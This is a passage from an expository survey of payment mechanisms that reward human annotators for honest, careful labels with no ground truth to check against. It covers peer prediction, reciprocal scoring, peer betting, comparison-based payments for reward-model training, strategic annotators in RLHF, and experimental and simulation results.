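- They share a common prior over the answer and everyone's signals, and know that they do.
- Different signals lead to different forecasts, so later traders can infer each earlier trader's signal from the forecast.
- Given the true answer, one trader's signal does not help predict another's.
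- There is a minimum δ and a minimum η that hold for every trader, so no signal is close to worthless or close to conclusive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that only the last assumption goes beyond what theorists usually assume about ordinary prediction markets. But in an ordinary market, the event still settles the contracts when the other assumptions fail. Here there is no observed event to settle them. If 57 traders all take their view from the same page of the guidelines, for example, they add roughly one signal between them, which is too little to offset a lie.

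The fourth assumption also limits what the market can forecast. In the rude-reply example, people's reactions are independent only once we know whether the reply is curt. With enough honest traders, the market therefore ends near 100% for every curt reply, although only 40% of people find such replies rude. A company that read the final forecast as the probability that the reply is rude would side with the minority, as the surprisingly popular rule did.

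Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered this design for a system in which groups reason about claims that no event can settle, such as "school should start at 9 am". They add that traders must not care about the answer and that the forecasts must not affect it. They also worry that in markets that don't check identities, one person could make all of the last k trades, so the "further signals" would all come from that person.

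Brown and McCormick's most serious objection is that the market is not generally truthful when traders start from different priors. Suppose the traders belong to two camps, and each camp dismisses the other's forecasts as noise. If the last trader comes from the first camp, the final forecast reflects that camp's prior, and members of the second camp lose money for honestly reporting theirs. They would do better to take the first camp's view into account, so ignoring it cannot be an equilibrium. Brown and McCormick suspect, however, that small differences in priors might do little harm.

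### Why repeating the last forecast earns nothing

It is an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the opening forecast of 50%, even though everyone then scores zero because nobody improves on it. A trader who honestly says 89% instead loses 0.46, because the last trader will say 50%, and the next trader earns the same 0.46 by moving the forecast back. If traders all repeat some other number, only the first earns anything, for moving the forecast there. Honest traders earn more than zero on average, which is an advantage over the quadratic version of peer prediction, where always saying no earns the most.

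A variant that pays traders sooner is much easier to exploit. If the company scores each trader against the person a fixed, even number of places later, traders can alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each trader then moves the forecast as far as possible and still matches the person they are scored against, which earns an infinite payout under the formula. Scoring everyone against the same last trader prevents this.

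The advantage of honesty over copying shrinks as the market goes on. In the rude-reply example, the first trader expects to earn 0.097 points by reading the reply instead of repeating the opening forecast. If that trader finds it rude, the second expects to earn only 0.034 points by reading it, and if the second agrees, the third expects 0.005. If reading takes effort worth 10 cents, the company would have to pay about $1 per point for the first trader to read the reply and about $20 per point for the third.

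Each trader's score starts where the previous one stopped, so in a market that opens at 50% the scores can never total more than log 2, or about 0.69 points, however many people the company scores. Yet the design relies on dozens of late traders to read the reply and correct earlier lies. A liar who pushes the forecast close to 0% or 100% also leaves the next few traders with little reason to check it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort that trading takes to future work, and call testing the market with real people the most important next step.

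### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, one of the three designers of that market, had earlier worked on a simpler method for questions such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Lehmann describes this as output agreement in groups, and it shares some of output agreement's weaknesses.

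Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is an equilibrium if all three give it. But suppose everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number. The others can then win only by doing it too, even if they don't know who that forecaster is.

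Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read an untranslated article will score better by ignoring it if nobody on the other team knows about it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Neither remedy is easy to apply to values. Two conscientious people can study the same joke and still disagree about whether it is offensive. The other team can find an article but not one annotator's private reaction, so an annotator with an unusual view still has to predict the usual one.

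The largest test supports the method for factual forecasts. Lehmann reports that 1,284 people recruited through the online platform Prolific each worked on ten forecasting tasks. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second was paid by a proper scoring rule based on the real outcomes, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. Both were more accurate than the first group.

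But the participants were predicting superforecasters, and the method normally requires people to predict others like themselves. Lehmann points out that the participants may have expected the superforecasters' answers to be close to the truth, in which case the best way to predict them was to look for the right answer. The superforecasters were paid according to real outcomes, so the experiment did not test whether two groups who score only each other will do serious work.

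In a second study, two teams of superforecasters did predict each other's estimates. They estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the teams' medians were fairly similar. Karger and colleagues say that the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. However, nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies not adopted. The method also rewards the teams for agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

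Lehmann describes two related experiments. In one, people forecast how much Australian films would earn and received a larger reward the closer they came to the median forecast. They did better than random guessing but worse than on other questions scored against real outcomes, though those questions may have been easier. In the other, people estimated the chances of unlikely events. Scoring them against a combination of other people's forecasts produced estimates about as accurate as scoring them against what actually happened.

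In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose also using reciprocal scoring for judgments of quality, such as how insightful an explanation is. Such judgments are closer than factual forecasts to what annotators do when they compare two answers, so the successful tests on factual forecasts provide little evidence of how well the method would work for them.

### Betting on the share of yes answers

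Peer betting asks for less reasoning than any of these methods. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, announce how many people they expect to answer yes to a question, and then turn each answer into a bet:

pay for yes = π × (actual share of yes − expected share of yes)

A "no" answer pays the same amount as a "yes" answer but with the opposite sign, and π sets the size of the stakes. If everybody gives the same answer, the researchers cancel all bets.

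In the rude-reply example, the expected share of yes answers is 22.5%. Someone who finds the reply rude expects 36.1% of people to say yes, so they expect to gain 0.136π by saying yes. Someone who doesn't find it rude expects 18.5%, so they expect to gain 0.04π by saying no. People who don't read the reply have no reason to expect more or less than 22.5%, so they expect to earn nothing from either answer.

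Averaged over both reactions, an annotator who reads the reply and answers honestly earns 0.061π. To cover effort worth 10 cents, π has to be at least $1.63, and an honest annotator in a large crowd then gains or loses about 29 cents on each reply. The quadratic peer prediction payment needed a range of $9 for the same task, because it depended on one randomly chosen colleague instead of the whole crowd. But if half of the crowd answers without reading, the share of yes answers moves only half as far from 22.5%, and π has to double.

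Baillon and colleagues' method needs only an agreed expectation of the share of yes answers, while Miller and colleagues' original payment needs a full common prior. When a survey runs repeatedly, the previous result can serve as the expectation. In Baillon's earlier design, called Bayesian markets, people trade an asset whose value is the share of yes answers. The surveyor doesn't need to know what share to expect, but Baillon and colleagues note that the design asks respondents for more than their answer.

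If everyone says yes without reading, nobody earns anything, but only because the bets are canceled. If 99 of 100 annotators say yes and one says no, the bets stand and each person who said yes earns 0.765π, more than twelve times the average for honest answers. This is not an equilibrium, because the person who said no would have done better by saying yes, but one careless click would produce it.

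Baillon and colleagues also include embarrassment in their model. People still honestly answer yes if the discomfort of saying yes is less than the discomfort of lying plus twice the expected gain from yes, and if the pay covers their effort. In the rude-reply example, twice the expected gain is 0.27π, or about 44 cents at the stakes above. Peer betting can therefore overcome mild embarrassment, but a company would need much higher stakes for answers that people are ashamed of.

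### Does peer betting make people work harder or confess more?

Baillon and colleagues tested how payment affected effort among 210 students in the United States. In each of ten tasks, participants saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to guess which one a virtual coin flip had selected. They knew roughly how the colors were divided between the boxes. Before guessing, they could see one ball from the selected box only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat £3.25. A second also gained 20 pence for each correct guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The third was paid by peer betting, with average stakes set to match.

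Many people in the flat-fee group counted anyway. The share of tasks in which people counted rose by 23 percentage points when they were paid for accuracy, and by 14 to 16 points with peer betting. Peer betting achieved nearly two thirds of the effect of paying for accuracy, without using the right answers. People who had seen a ball usually picked the box it pointed to, even for a flat fee, since they had no reason to do otherwise. The experiment is good evidence that peer betting motivates effort, but it could not show whether peer betting overcomes a temptation to lie.

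The second experiment included such a temptation. In October and November 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the United Kingdom whether, in the past seven days, they had been in each of eight situations that COVID-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing an elevator or standing too close to someone in a queue. The main comparison used 642 people over two weeks. Some received a flat fee, some received the same fee and saw the previous week's results, and some bet on whether the share of "true" answers would be higher or lower than the week before.

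On questions about whether something had happened at least once, people in the betting group answered "true" more often than those paid a flat fee, by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 to 9 in the second. Seeing the previous results without betting had no clear effect, so the results alone do not explain the difference. The difference was much less apparent on questions about whether something had happened at least twice.

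Baillon and colleagues had expected more admissions if the bets worked, because people tend to forget or hide such behavior. But nobody knew what the students had done, and the bet also pays anyone who correctly predicts that "true" answers will become more common, whatever their own behavior. A student could have answered "true" just because they expected other students to be more forthcoming once money was involved, or thought that people were growing tired of the rules.

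## Can the comparisons that train a reward model be paid for in this way?

Most of the payments described so far were designed for yes-or-no questions, ratings or forecasts, but reward models learn mainly from comparisons between two answers. Comparisons are easier to pay for in one respect, because a company can arrange them so that neither choice is more common than the other.

### Why matching is safer for comparisons

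Output agreement failed for rude replies because even people who found a reply rude expected most peers to say it wasn't. If the company randomly labels the two answers in a comparison A and B, the chance that a peer prefers A is 50% before anyone reads them. Any evidence in A's favor lifts that chance above 50%, so an annotator who prefers A does best by saying so.

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows which answer has which score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, 73% of people prefer the better of two answers whose scores differ by 1, and 88% prefer the best answer to the worst. Two people therefore agree 61% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 79% of the time when they differ by 2. Someone who prefers A to B doesn't know how far apart the two scores are, so they should expect a peer to agree with probability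 67%.

This works only if everyone shares the same underlying ranking of the answers and differs only by random error, which is doubtful for disputed values. Lazy annotators can also do well. If they all pick whichever answer appears first, they match every time, while honest annotators match 67% of the time. Showing each person the answers in a different random order reduces the lazy annotators' matches to 50%, but annotators can still match by all judging on length, as in the earlier example of short replies.

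### A bonus and a penalty

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for comparisons under which lazy strategies, such as always picking the first answer, earn nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh's earlier payment subtracts the agreement between reports on unrelated, interchangeable tasks. Comparisons are not interchangeable, because someone who learns that A beats B and B beats C has reason to think that A beats C. The new payment uses this link between comparisons.

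Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carol compares C with A. Each report counts as +1 if the person picks the first answer named and −1 if they pick the second. Ann receives

pay = (Ann's report × Ben's report) − (Ann's report × Carol's report)

If Ann prefers A to B, then A is probably one of the better answers and B one of the worse. She should therefore think that C is more likely to beat B (58% with the scores above) than to beat A (42%). If she says she prefers A, she gains when Ben picks C and loses when Carol picks C.

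| Ben's choice | Carol's choice | Chance, if Ann prefers A | Pay for saying A | Pay for saying B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C over B | A over C | 29% | +2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | 13% | −2 | +2 |

Ann expects to earn 0.33 by answering honestly and to lose 0.33 by lying. In the last row, her honest answer completes a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is the only case where she loses money by saying A, so we can see the payment as a penalty for reports that don't fit any single ranking.

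Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium. Among the other equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, the only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone names the answer they think is worse. Equilibria in which people use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

The proof assumes that annotators can base their reports only on their judgment of which answer is better. If all three judged by length instead, their reports would never form a cycle, and Ann would earn 0.67 on average, twice what she would earn by reporting honestly.

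The proof also assumes strong stochastic transitivity: if most people prefer A to B, and most prefer B to C, then the share who prefer A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry formula has this property, so a company that trains its reward model in the usual way already assumes it.

A weaker assumption, that most people prefer A to C, is not enough. Suppose that 90% prefer the best answer to the middle one and 90% prefer the middle one to the worst, but only 60% prefer the best to the worst. This could happen if neighboring answers differ by one obvious flaw, while the best and the worst differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare. Given that Ann prefers A to B, C is then more likely to beat A than to beat B, and she loses 0.21 per comparison by answering honestly.

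Each annotator has to judge only one pair, but the company needs at least three answers to every prompt and enough comparisons to complete the triangles. Adding those comparisons can make an arbitrary list of pairs up to six times as long.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data in which 249 women in Japan had each ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount for their actual rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The women were all aged 30 to 49, had grown up in similar regions, and had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. Chen and colleagues chose such a uniform group to limit violations of transitivity, but they report that the payment still worked when they relaxed these criteria.

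The same formula works whenever one person is more likely than another to agree with Ann. On a social network, for example, her bonus can depend on a friend's answer and her penalty on a stranger's. Chen and colleagues tested this on records of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, where the question was whether each user listened to Lady Gaga. True answers would have earned 0.37 on average and random ones about zero. A company could use this version for opinions that cluster in communities, but it would have to know who its annotators' friends are.

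Chen and colleagues leave the effort of reading out of their model and defer it to future work. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model both effort and honesty in comparisons. They define three properties that a payment should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. They propose a method, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

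### Paying for a whole ranking

OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers at a time instead of judging separate pairs. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay for such rankings using the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Summed over all of an annotator's peers,

pay = pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order

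Suppose Ann ranks four answers A, B, C, D and Ben ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, so Ann earns 5 − 1 = 4 from the comparison with Ben. If Ben's ranking had been the reverse of hers, she would have lost 6.

This is output agreement applied to every pair, and it rewards honest answers under a condition that Chen and colleagues call stochastic order consistency. If A is truly better than B, any set of impressions in which an annotator rates A above B must be more likely than the same set with the impressions of A and B exchanged. The answers must also be interchangeable before anyone reads them, and an annotator's errors must not favor particular answers, though some annotators may make more errors than others.

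To see why this is enough, suppose Ann rates A above B. For each possible true order, the chance that Ben's impressions also favor A, minus the chance that he has the same impressions with A and B exchanged, depends on the product

[P(Ben's impressions) − P(Ben's, exchanged)] × [P(Ann's impressions) − P(Ann's, exchanged)]

Both brackets are positive if A is truly better and negative if B is, so their product is positive either way. Ben is therefore more likely to agree with Ann than to disagree, whatever else she has noticed about the answers. Because the payment adds up pair by pair, she does best by ranking every pair honestly.

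This also avoids the drifting cut-off that arose when annotators had to turn a degree of rudeness into a yes or a no. Someone who only just prefers A to B still expects most peers to prefer A, because the cut-off is a tie between the two. But the cut-off can move if annotators share a bias. In the same model of impressions, if everyone is known to favor the longer answer in close calls, each person gains by favoring it slightly more than the others, so the bias grows until everyone picks the longer answer.

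Annotators could also agree to submit one fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen, and collect the highest possible payment. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each annotator. They prove that if this stops people from coordinating on labels or positions, honesty pays more than anything else except everyone reversing their rankings. Rephrasing is awkward for value judgments because a rude reply may no longer be rude once rephrased. Annotators can also still coordinate on any feature that shuffling and rephrasing leave unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who rank peer reviews by the reviewers' institutions, and acknowledge that their payment method would not work well there.

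### Annotators who dislike risk

Most peer-based payments guarantee only that honesty pays best on average. But an annotator with rent due may prefer a smaller but safer amount, and a company may stop hiring people who score badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, called stochastic dominance. For every amount w, and every other strategy,

P(pay is at least w, if honest) ≥ P(pay is at least w, with the other strategy)

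When this holds and the others are honest, honesty is the best choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, however they feel about risk. For instance, with a single payment under the bonus-penalty formula, Ann in the example above has an 87% chance of avoiding a loss and a 29% chance of earning 2 if she is honest. If she lies, those chances fall to 71% and 13%.

Adding up several payments can destroy this property. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* gives an example in which Ann ranks three answers and is paid for matching three peers, each of whom judged one pair. Ben compared A with B and Carol compared A with C, both accurately. Dan compared B with C, but his judgment was no more accurate than a coin flip. Ann believes that the order is A, B, C but considers reporting B, A, C. She gets the lowest payment only if Ben and Carol both contradict her. They both contradict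 the honest ranking if A is really the worst answer, as it is in two of the six possible orders, but they both contradict the false ranking only if the real order is C, A, B. Honesty pays more on average, but it also carries a higher chance of the lowest payment. Chen and colleagues therefore score each person against one randomly chosen peer when people judge different sets of answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that no existing peer prediction payment had this property without strong assumptions about people's signals. The fixed-prize lottery described earlier always produces it, but makes payments noisier. They measure the effect of this noise by sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the standard deviation of the score. Splitting the questions into groups, running a separate lottery for each and averaging the results recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

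For yes-or-no questions, they also propose a method called enforced agreement. The company decides in advance how many yes answers each annotator will have, changes randomly chosen answers to reach that number, and then pays for matches with a peer's answers. If the number is 22.5% of the rude-reply questions, an annotator who always answers no has random answers changed to yes and matches an honest peer about 65% of the time, compared with about 71% for an honest annotator. When there are more than two possible answers, honesty still pays best on average but no longer dominates.

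The Kendall tau payment needs no such adjustment. Chen and colleagues prove that, under stochastic order consistency, an honest ranking dominates every other ranking when peers are honest. Repeatedly swapping neighboring answers that are in the wrong order turns any false ranking into the honest one. Each swap changes only one comparison with each peer. Since peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order, each swap raises or leaves unchanged the chance of being paid at least any given amount.

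Simulations matched the theorem. In 600 runs, 25 simulated annotators ranked 30 items according to standard models of noisy judgment. Honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given level of pay. As the number of items grew, the payment also became more sensitive to an annotator's accuracy than any alternative Chen and colleagues tested.

The results were less clear on the sushi data, this time with samples of 25 people's rankings. The real rankings usually earned more than random ones, but did not dominate them at every level. When Chen and colleagues scrambled one person's ranking by swapping neighboring items, that person's average pay fell as the number of swaps rose. The sushi data is a useful test because tastes have no correct answer. The test shows what these rankings would have earned, but because nobody had been paid for them, it can't show whether payment would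 have changed them.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

All of these payments are designed for annotators who care only about money, but some may also care what the finished model does. Suppose a model can give frank or gentle answers, and the company estimates each of three annotators' scores separately and averages them. The table shows how much more each annotator values frank answers than gentle ones, and how often each would choose the frank one under the Bradley–Terry formula.

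| | Honest score gap | Chooses frank | Gap if Ann exaggerates | Chooses frank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | +1.5 | 82% | +3.0 | 95% |
| Ben | −1.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 27% |
| Carol | −0.8 | 31% | −0.8 | 31% |
| Average | −0.1 | 47% | +0.4 | 51% |
| Median | −0.8 | | −0.8 | |

If everyone is honest, the average score slightly favors gentle answers. Ann can reverse this by choosing the frank answer in nearly all the cases where she would honestly have hesitated, and no single choice would look suspicious. The company would get the same result if it pooled everyone's choices instead of averaging their scores, because the share of frank choices would rise above half.

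People can also gain by lying about things they don't care about. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. The first answer scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both people are honest, the first answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the first answer's total falls to 0.5, so the second answer wins and Ann gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

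In the worst case, one such person can ruin the result for everyone. Suppose all the other annotators want detail, which only the first answer has. Ann wants humor, and the second answer has a little, plus many emojis that nobody cares about. If Ann claims to love emojis, the second answer can win even though it is almost worthless to everyone, including her.

The paper proves that, without further assumptions, any training procedure that nobody can manipulate can produce a result far worse than the best available one. With k annotators, the result's total value to them can be as little as 1/k of the best result's, or 2.5% with 40 annotators. The proof treats the annotators as voters. A classic theorem in voting theory shows that a rule with no random element that voters cannot manipulate must either always choose the same voter's favorite or have at most two possible outcomes. If that voter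 is Ann, the rule picks her favorite answer even when she likes another nearly as much and everyone else thinks her favorite is the worst.

Allowing chance makes the rule fairer but does not remove this limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is chosen. With Ann, Ben and Carol, the model would give frank answers a third of the time. The paper finds that ordinary RLHF with anonymous annotators amounts to such a lottery in a limiting case where behavior has no randomness, provided each person's share of the labeling is the same for every question.

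Outside that case, annotators may have reason to manipulate ordinary RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that when annotators differ in ways the company doesn't record, the reward model in effect combines their preferences by the Borda count. This voting method gives each option points for every rival it beats, so voters can help their favorite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they think that rival is second best.

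A median is much harder to manipulate. In the example with Ann, Ben and Carol, the median is Carol's −0.8, and Ann cannot raise it because her value is already above it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bases a training method on this idea. The method uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much they value each feature of an answer, such as warmth or detail, and then takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values that fit the data.

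The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The only information then needed about each feature is whether more of it is good or bad. Suppose Ann wants more warmth. She gets it if the median report also favors more, and if it doesn't, she cannot change the median by exaggerating.

Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the limit on what Ann can gain halves when each annotator judges four times as many comparisons. The guarantee on the model's quality includes an error term that grows with the number of annotators, so doubling their number requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term constant. The proofs also assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than the neural networks that companies train.

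The quality guarantee also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average. But if 60% of people value a feature at −1 and 40% value it at +3, the average is +0.6 and the median is −1, however many people the company asks. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong feelings that people report honestly.

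Annotators may also misreport to gain influence over later rounds. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study a platform that gives each worker a weight and updates it over time. They show how a badly chosen rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 for a forecast within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes that an event is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from saying so, and 0.6 from claiming that it is 80% likely. Hao and Duan replace this with

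new weight = old weight × [1 − α × (report − outcome)²]

where α sets how quickly the weights change. This pays for honesty with influence, using the same squared error as a proper scoring rule. It therefore needs an outcome, and their main example is traffic congestion, which sensors in the road can confirm later.

When there is no outcome to check reports against, a platform can estimate each worker's reliability from the reports alone. Hao and Duan prove that a common way of doing this is not truthful, because workers can increase the weight their reports receive by siding with the majority. A company that gives more weight to annotators who usually agree with the others is therefore using a form of output agreement that rewards them with influence instead of money.

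Large enough payments could outweigh an annotator's wish to steer the model. Under the bonus-penalty formula in the earlier example, a false comparison lowers Ann's score by 0.65 points on average. At 10 cents per point, she would lie only if changing one comparison were worth more than 6.5 cents to her. It probably isn't worth that much to most annotators, since one comparison among thousands barely changes a reward model. It may be worth more to an activist or to a group that coordinates its answers.

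### Trials with paid annotators

No published study appears to have used any of these payments for comparisons that then trained a reward model. The closest experiment is in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which recruited 90 people on Prolific to judge answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety comparisons. They earned a bonus if they got all the test questions right, regardless of what other annotators reported. For half of them, the test questions were real comparisons on which an existing reward model had given one answer a probability of more than 99.99% of being preferred. These questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better than the artificial questions given to the other half.

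## Do people report sincerely or settle on an easy shared answer?

Even when honest reporting is an equilibrium, people may settle on a different equilibrium. Miller and colleagues thought the honest one would stand out, since people who cannot talk to each other would find it hard to agree on anything else. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk.

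### A game about Halloween candy

Participants imagined being children trick-or-treating at a house of unknown type. Half of all houses give out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half give them out 70% of the time. Both types give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child in a group secretly receives one candy from the same house. A clown then asks what they got and pays each child according to everyone's answers. A child with M&M's should estimate a 59% chance that another child got M&M's, and a child with gummy bears should estimate a 34% chance.

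Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They could not talk, but they could always see the payment table and how many of the others had claimed each candy in earlier rounds. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy and that the clown could not check. Everyone got $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, and honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

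| Payment rule | Groups | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Groups in an uninformative equilibrium by the end | Honest groups by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 103 of three | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's, a few on gummy bears | About 5% |
| Any match pays the same | 104 of three | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears, a few on M&M's | Under 4% |
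| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 103 of four | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimity pays badly | 103 of four | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Reports alone don't reveal a player's strategy, because someone who gets M&M's and says so may be honest or may say it every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player has an unseen strategy that can change between rounds. A strategy consists of two probabilities, the chance of claiming M&M's after getting them and the chance of claiming them after getting gummy bears. Perfect honesty would be 1 and 0. The researchers estimated four strategies for each payment rule from the data. When M&M's paid most, one strategy was nearly honest (0.99 and 0.04), and another was to claim M&M's almost always (1.00 and 0.99). They then worked out each player's most likely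 sequence of strategies. A cruder method, based on unbroken runs of reports that fit an equilibrium, classified the groups in almost the same way.

When M&M's paid most, the share of groups in which everyone always claimed them rose from 8% to 46%. A third of the players claimed M&M's from start to finish, and another third switched to always claiming them. The payment table implies that once about a fifth of players always claim M&M's, a player with gummy bears earns more by claiming M&M's too, even if everyone else is honest.

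Paying equally for any match, which is output agreement with a small consolation prize, slowed the shift from honest reporting to a shared answer. Twice as many players began honestly (32% instead of 16%), but most of the groups that converged settled on gummy bears. Gummy bears make up 55% of all candies, and this slight majority was enough to make them the focal answer. Players said in the exit survey that they had picked gummy bears because they were more common.

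The last two rules removed the profit from unanimity, and groups mostly stopped coordinating, but they didn't become honest. Under the rule where unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half of the players used a strategy close to flipping a coin. Under the rule where it paid badly, 26% of players still ended up always claiming M&M's. Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat 90 cents per round to play alone. Two thirds of them were honest throughout the game, compared with 15% to 20% under three of the four peer-based rules.

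This is the most discouraging experiment on peer prediction, but its game was easy to exploit. Lehmann points out that players had many rounds to learn to coordinate and could see what each outcome paid. A company can rematch annotators at random and hide other people's reports. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to look at a candy, whereas an annotator on a flat fee can skip the reading. Gao and colleagues suspect that their flat-fee players were honest because honesty was simplest. Those players also saw nobody else's reports, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid. All four rules scored one item at a time, so the experiment did not test the payments that compare agreement across tasks, which theorists designed to make constant answers worthless.

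### How a population drifts

Simulations can compare more payments than an experiment can. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), borrowed a model from evolutionary biology. A large population starts with some mixture of strategies, such as honesty and always saying yes, and people gradually move to whatever pays better:

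change in a strategy's share = its share × (its average pay − the population's average pay)

In one of their examples, half of the items deserve a yes and half a no. People perceive the yes items correctly 90% of the time and the no items 80% of the time. If everyone is honest under output agreement, reports match 75% of the time. If 35% of people instead always say yes, they match each other every time and match honest people 55% of the time, for an average of 71%. Honest people average only 68%. The group that always says yes therefore grows, which widens its advantage, until nobody is honest. This happens whenever that group starts above about 31% of the population, so honesty can disappear even if two thirds of people start out honest.

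Payments that compare agreement across tasks have no such tipping point in this example. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always saying yes earns zero no matter what other people do. Honest people earn more than zero as long as other honest people remain, so the share of honest people grows from any starting mix that includes them.

Shnayder and colleagues repeated the exercise with 104 grading questions from online courses, starting each from 100 random mixtures of strategies. The strategies included always giving the same grade, shifting every grade up or down, and merging neighboring grades. Honesty prevailed most reliably under Correlated Agreement, which pays for any positively correlated pair of answers, and seldom did under output agreement or Miller and colleagues' method. A payment that punishes unanimity, like the last two in the candy game, did poorly in two simpler examples because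 populations settled near unanimity, with a few dissenters to avoid the penalty. According to Lehmann, *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) finds that honesty remains an equilibrium under Correlated Agreement when people learn from their past rewards.

These simulations leave out some ways that payments fail. People in the model can distort or ignore their own judgment, but they can't switch to a different signal, such as the length of a reply. The researchers also broke ties in favor of honesty and assumed the students' actual grades were honest. They left out the randomness of individual payments, which makes it hard for real people to notice which strategy pays.

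A different problem arises when people perceive more than they can report. In Frongillo and colleagues' model of rudeness as a matter of degree, described earlier, output agreement makes the cut-off between yes and no drift away from the average impression, which is zero. If everyone adjusts fully each time, a person whose impression is twice the current cut-off is indifferent between answering yes and no, so the cut-off doubles every round. By the same calculation, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment the cut-off shrinks to about 27% of its previous value each round.

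| Round | Cut-off under output agreement | Share saying yes | Cut-off under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | Share saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 0.40 | 39% | 0.40 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 29% | 0.11 | 47% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 13% | 0.03 | 49% |
| 3 | 3.20 | 1% | 0.01 | 50% |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the reports stay informative because people still say yes to the ruder half of the replies, but they don't apply the stricter standard for rudeness that the company announced. Frongillo and colleagues find that in many cases this payment has only one equilibrium cut-off besides the useless ones, and that the spread of people's impressions determines where it is. They reach similar conclusions about the determinant rule and Witkowski and Parkes's version of the Bayesian truth serum. Most of the honest equilibria that exist when people perceive only "rude" or "not rude"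 disappear when they perceive degrees of rudeness.

The proposed remedy is to ask annotators a finer-grained question than the company needs answered. Under Correlated Agreement, for example, they might rate the rudeness of replies as low, medium or high, and the company would then convert the ratings to yes or no. With suitable settings, this gives the company a wider choice of stable cut-offs, though still not every cut-off it might want.

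### Trials that went better

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tried a version of the peer truth serum on students in an artificial intelligence course in Switzerland. Like the original, it pays more for matching another person on a rare answer:

pay for a match = α × (1/R − 1)

pay for a mismatch = −α

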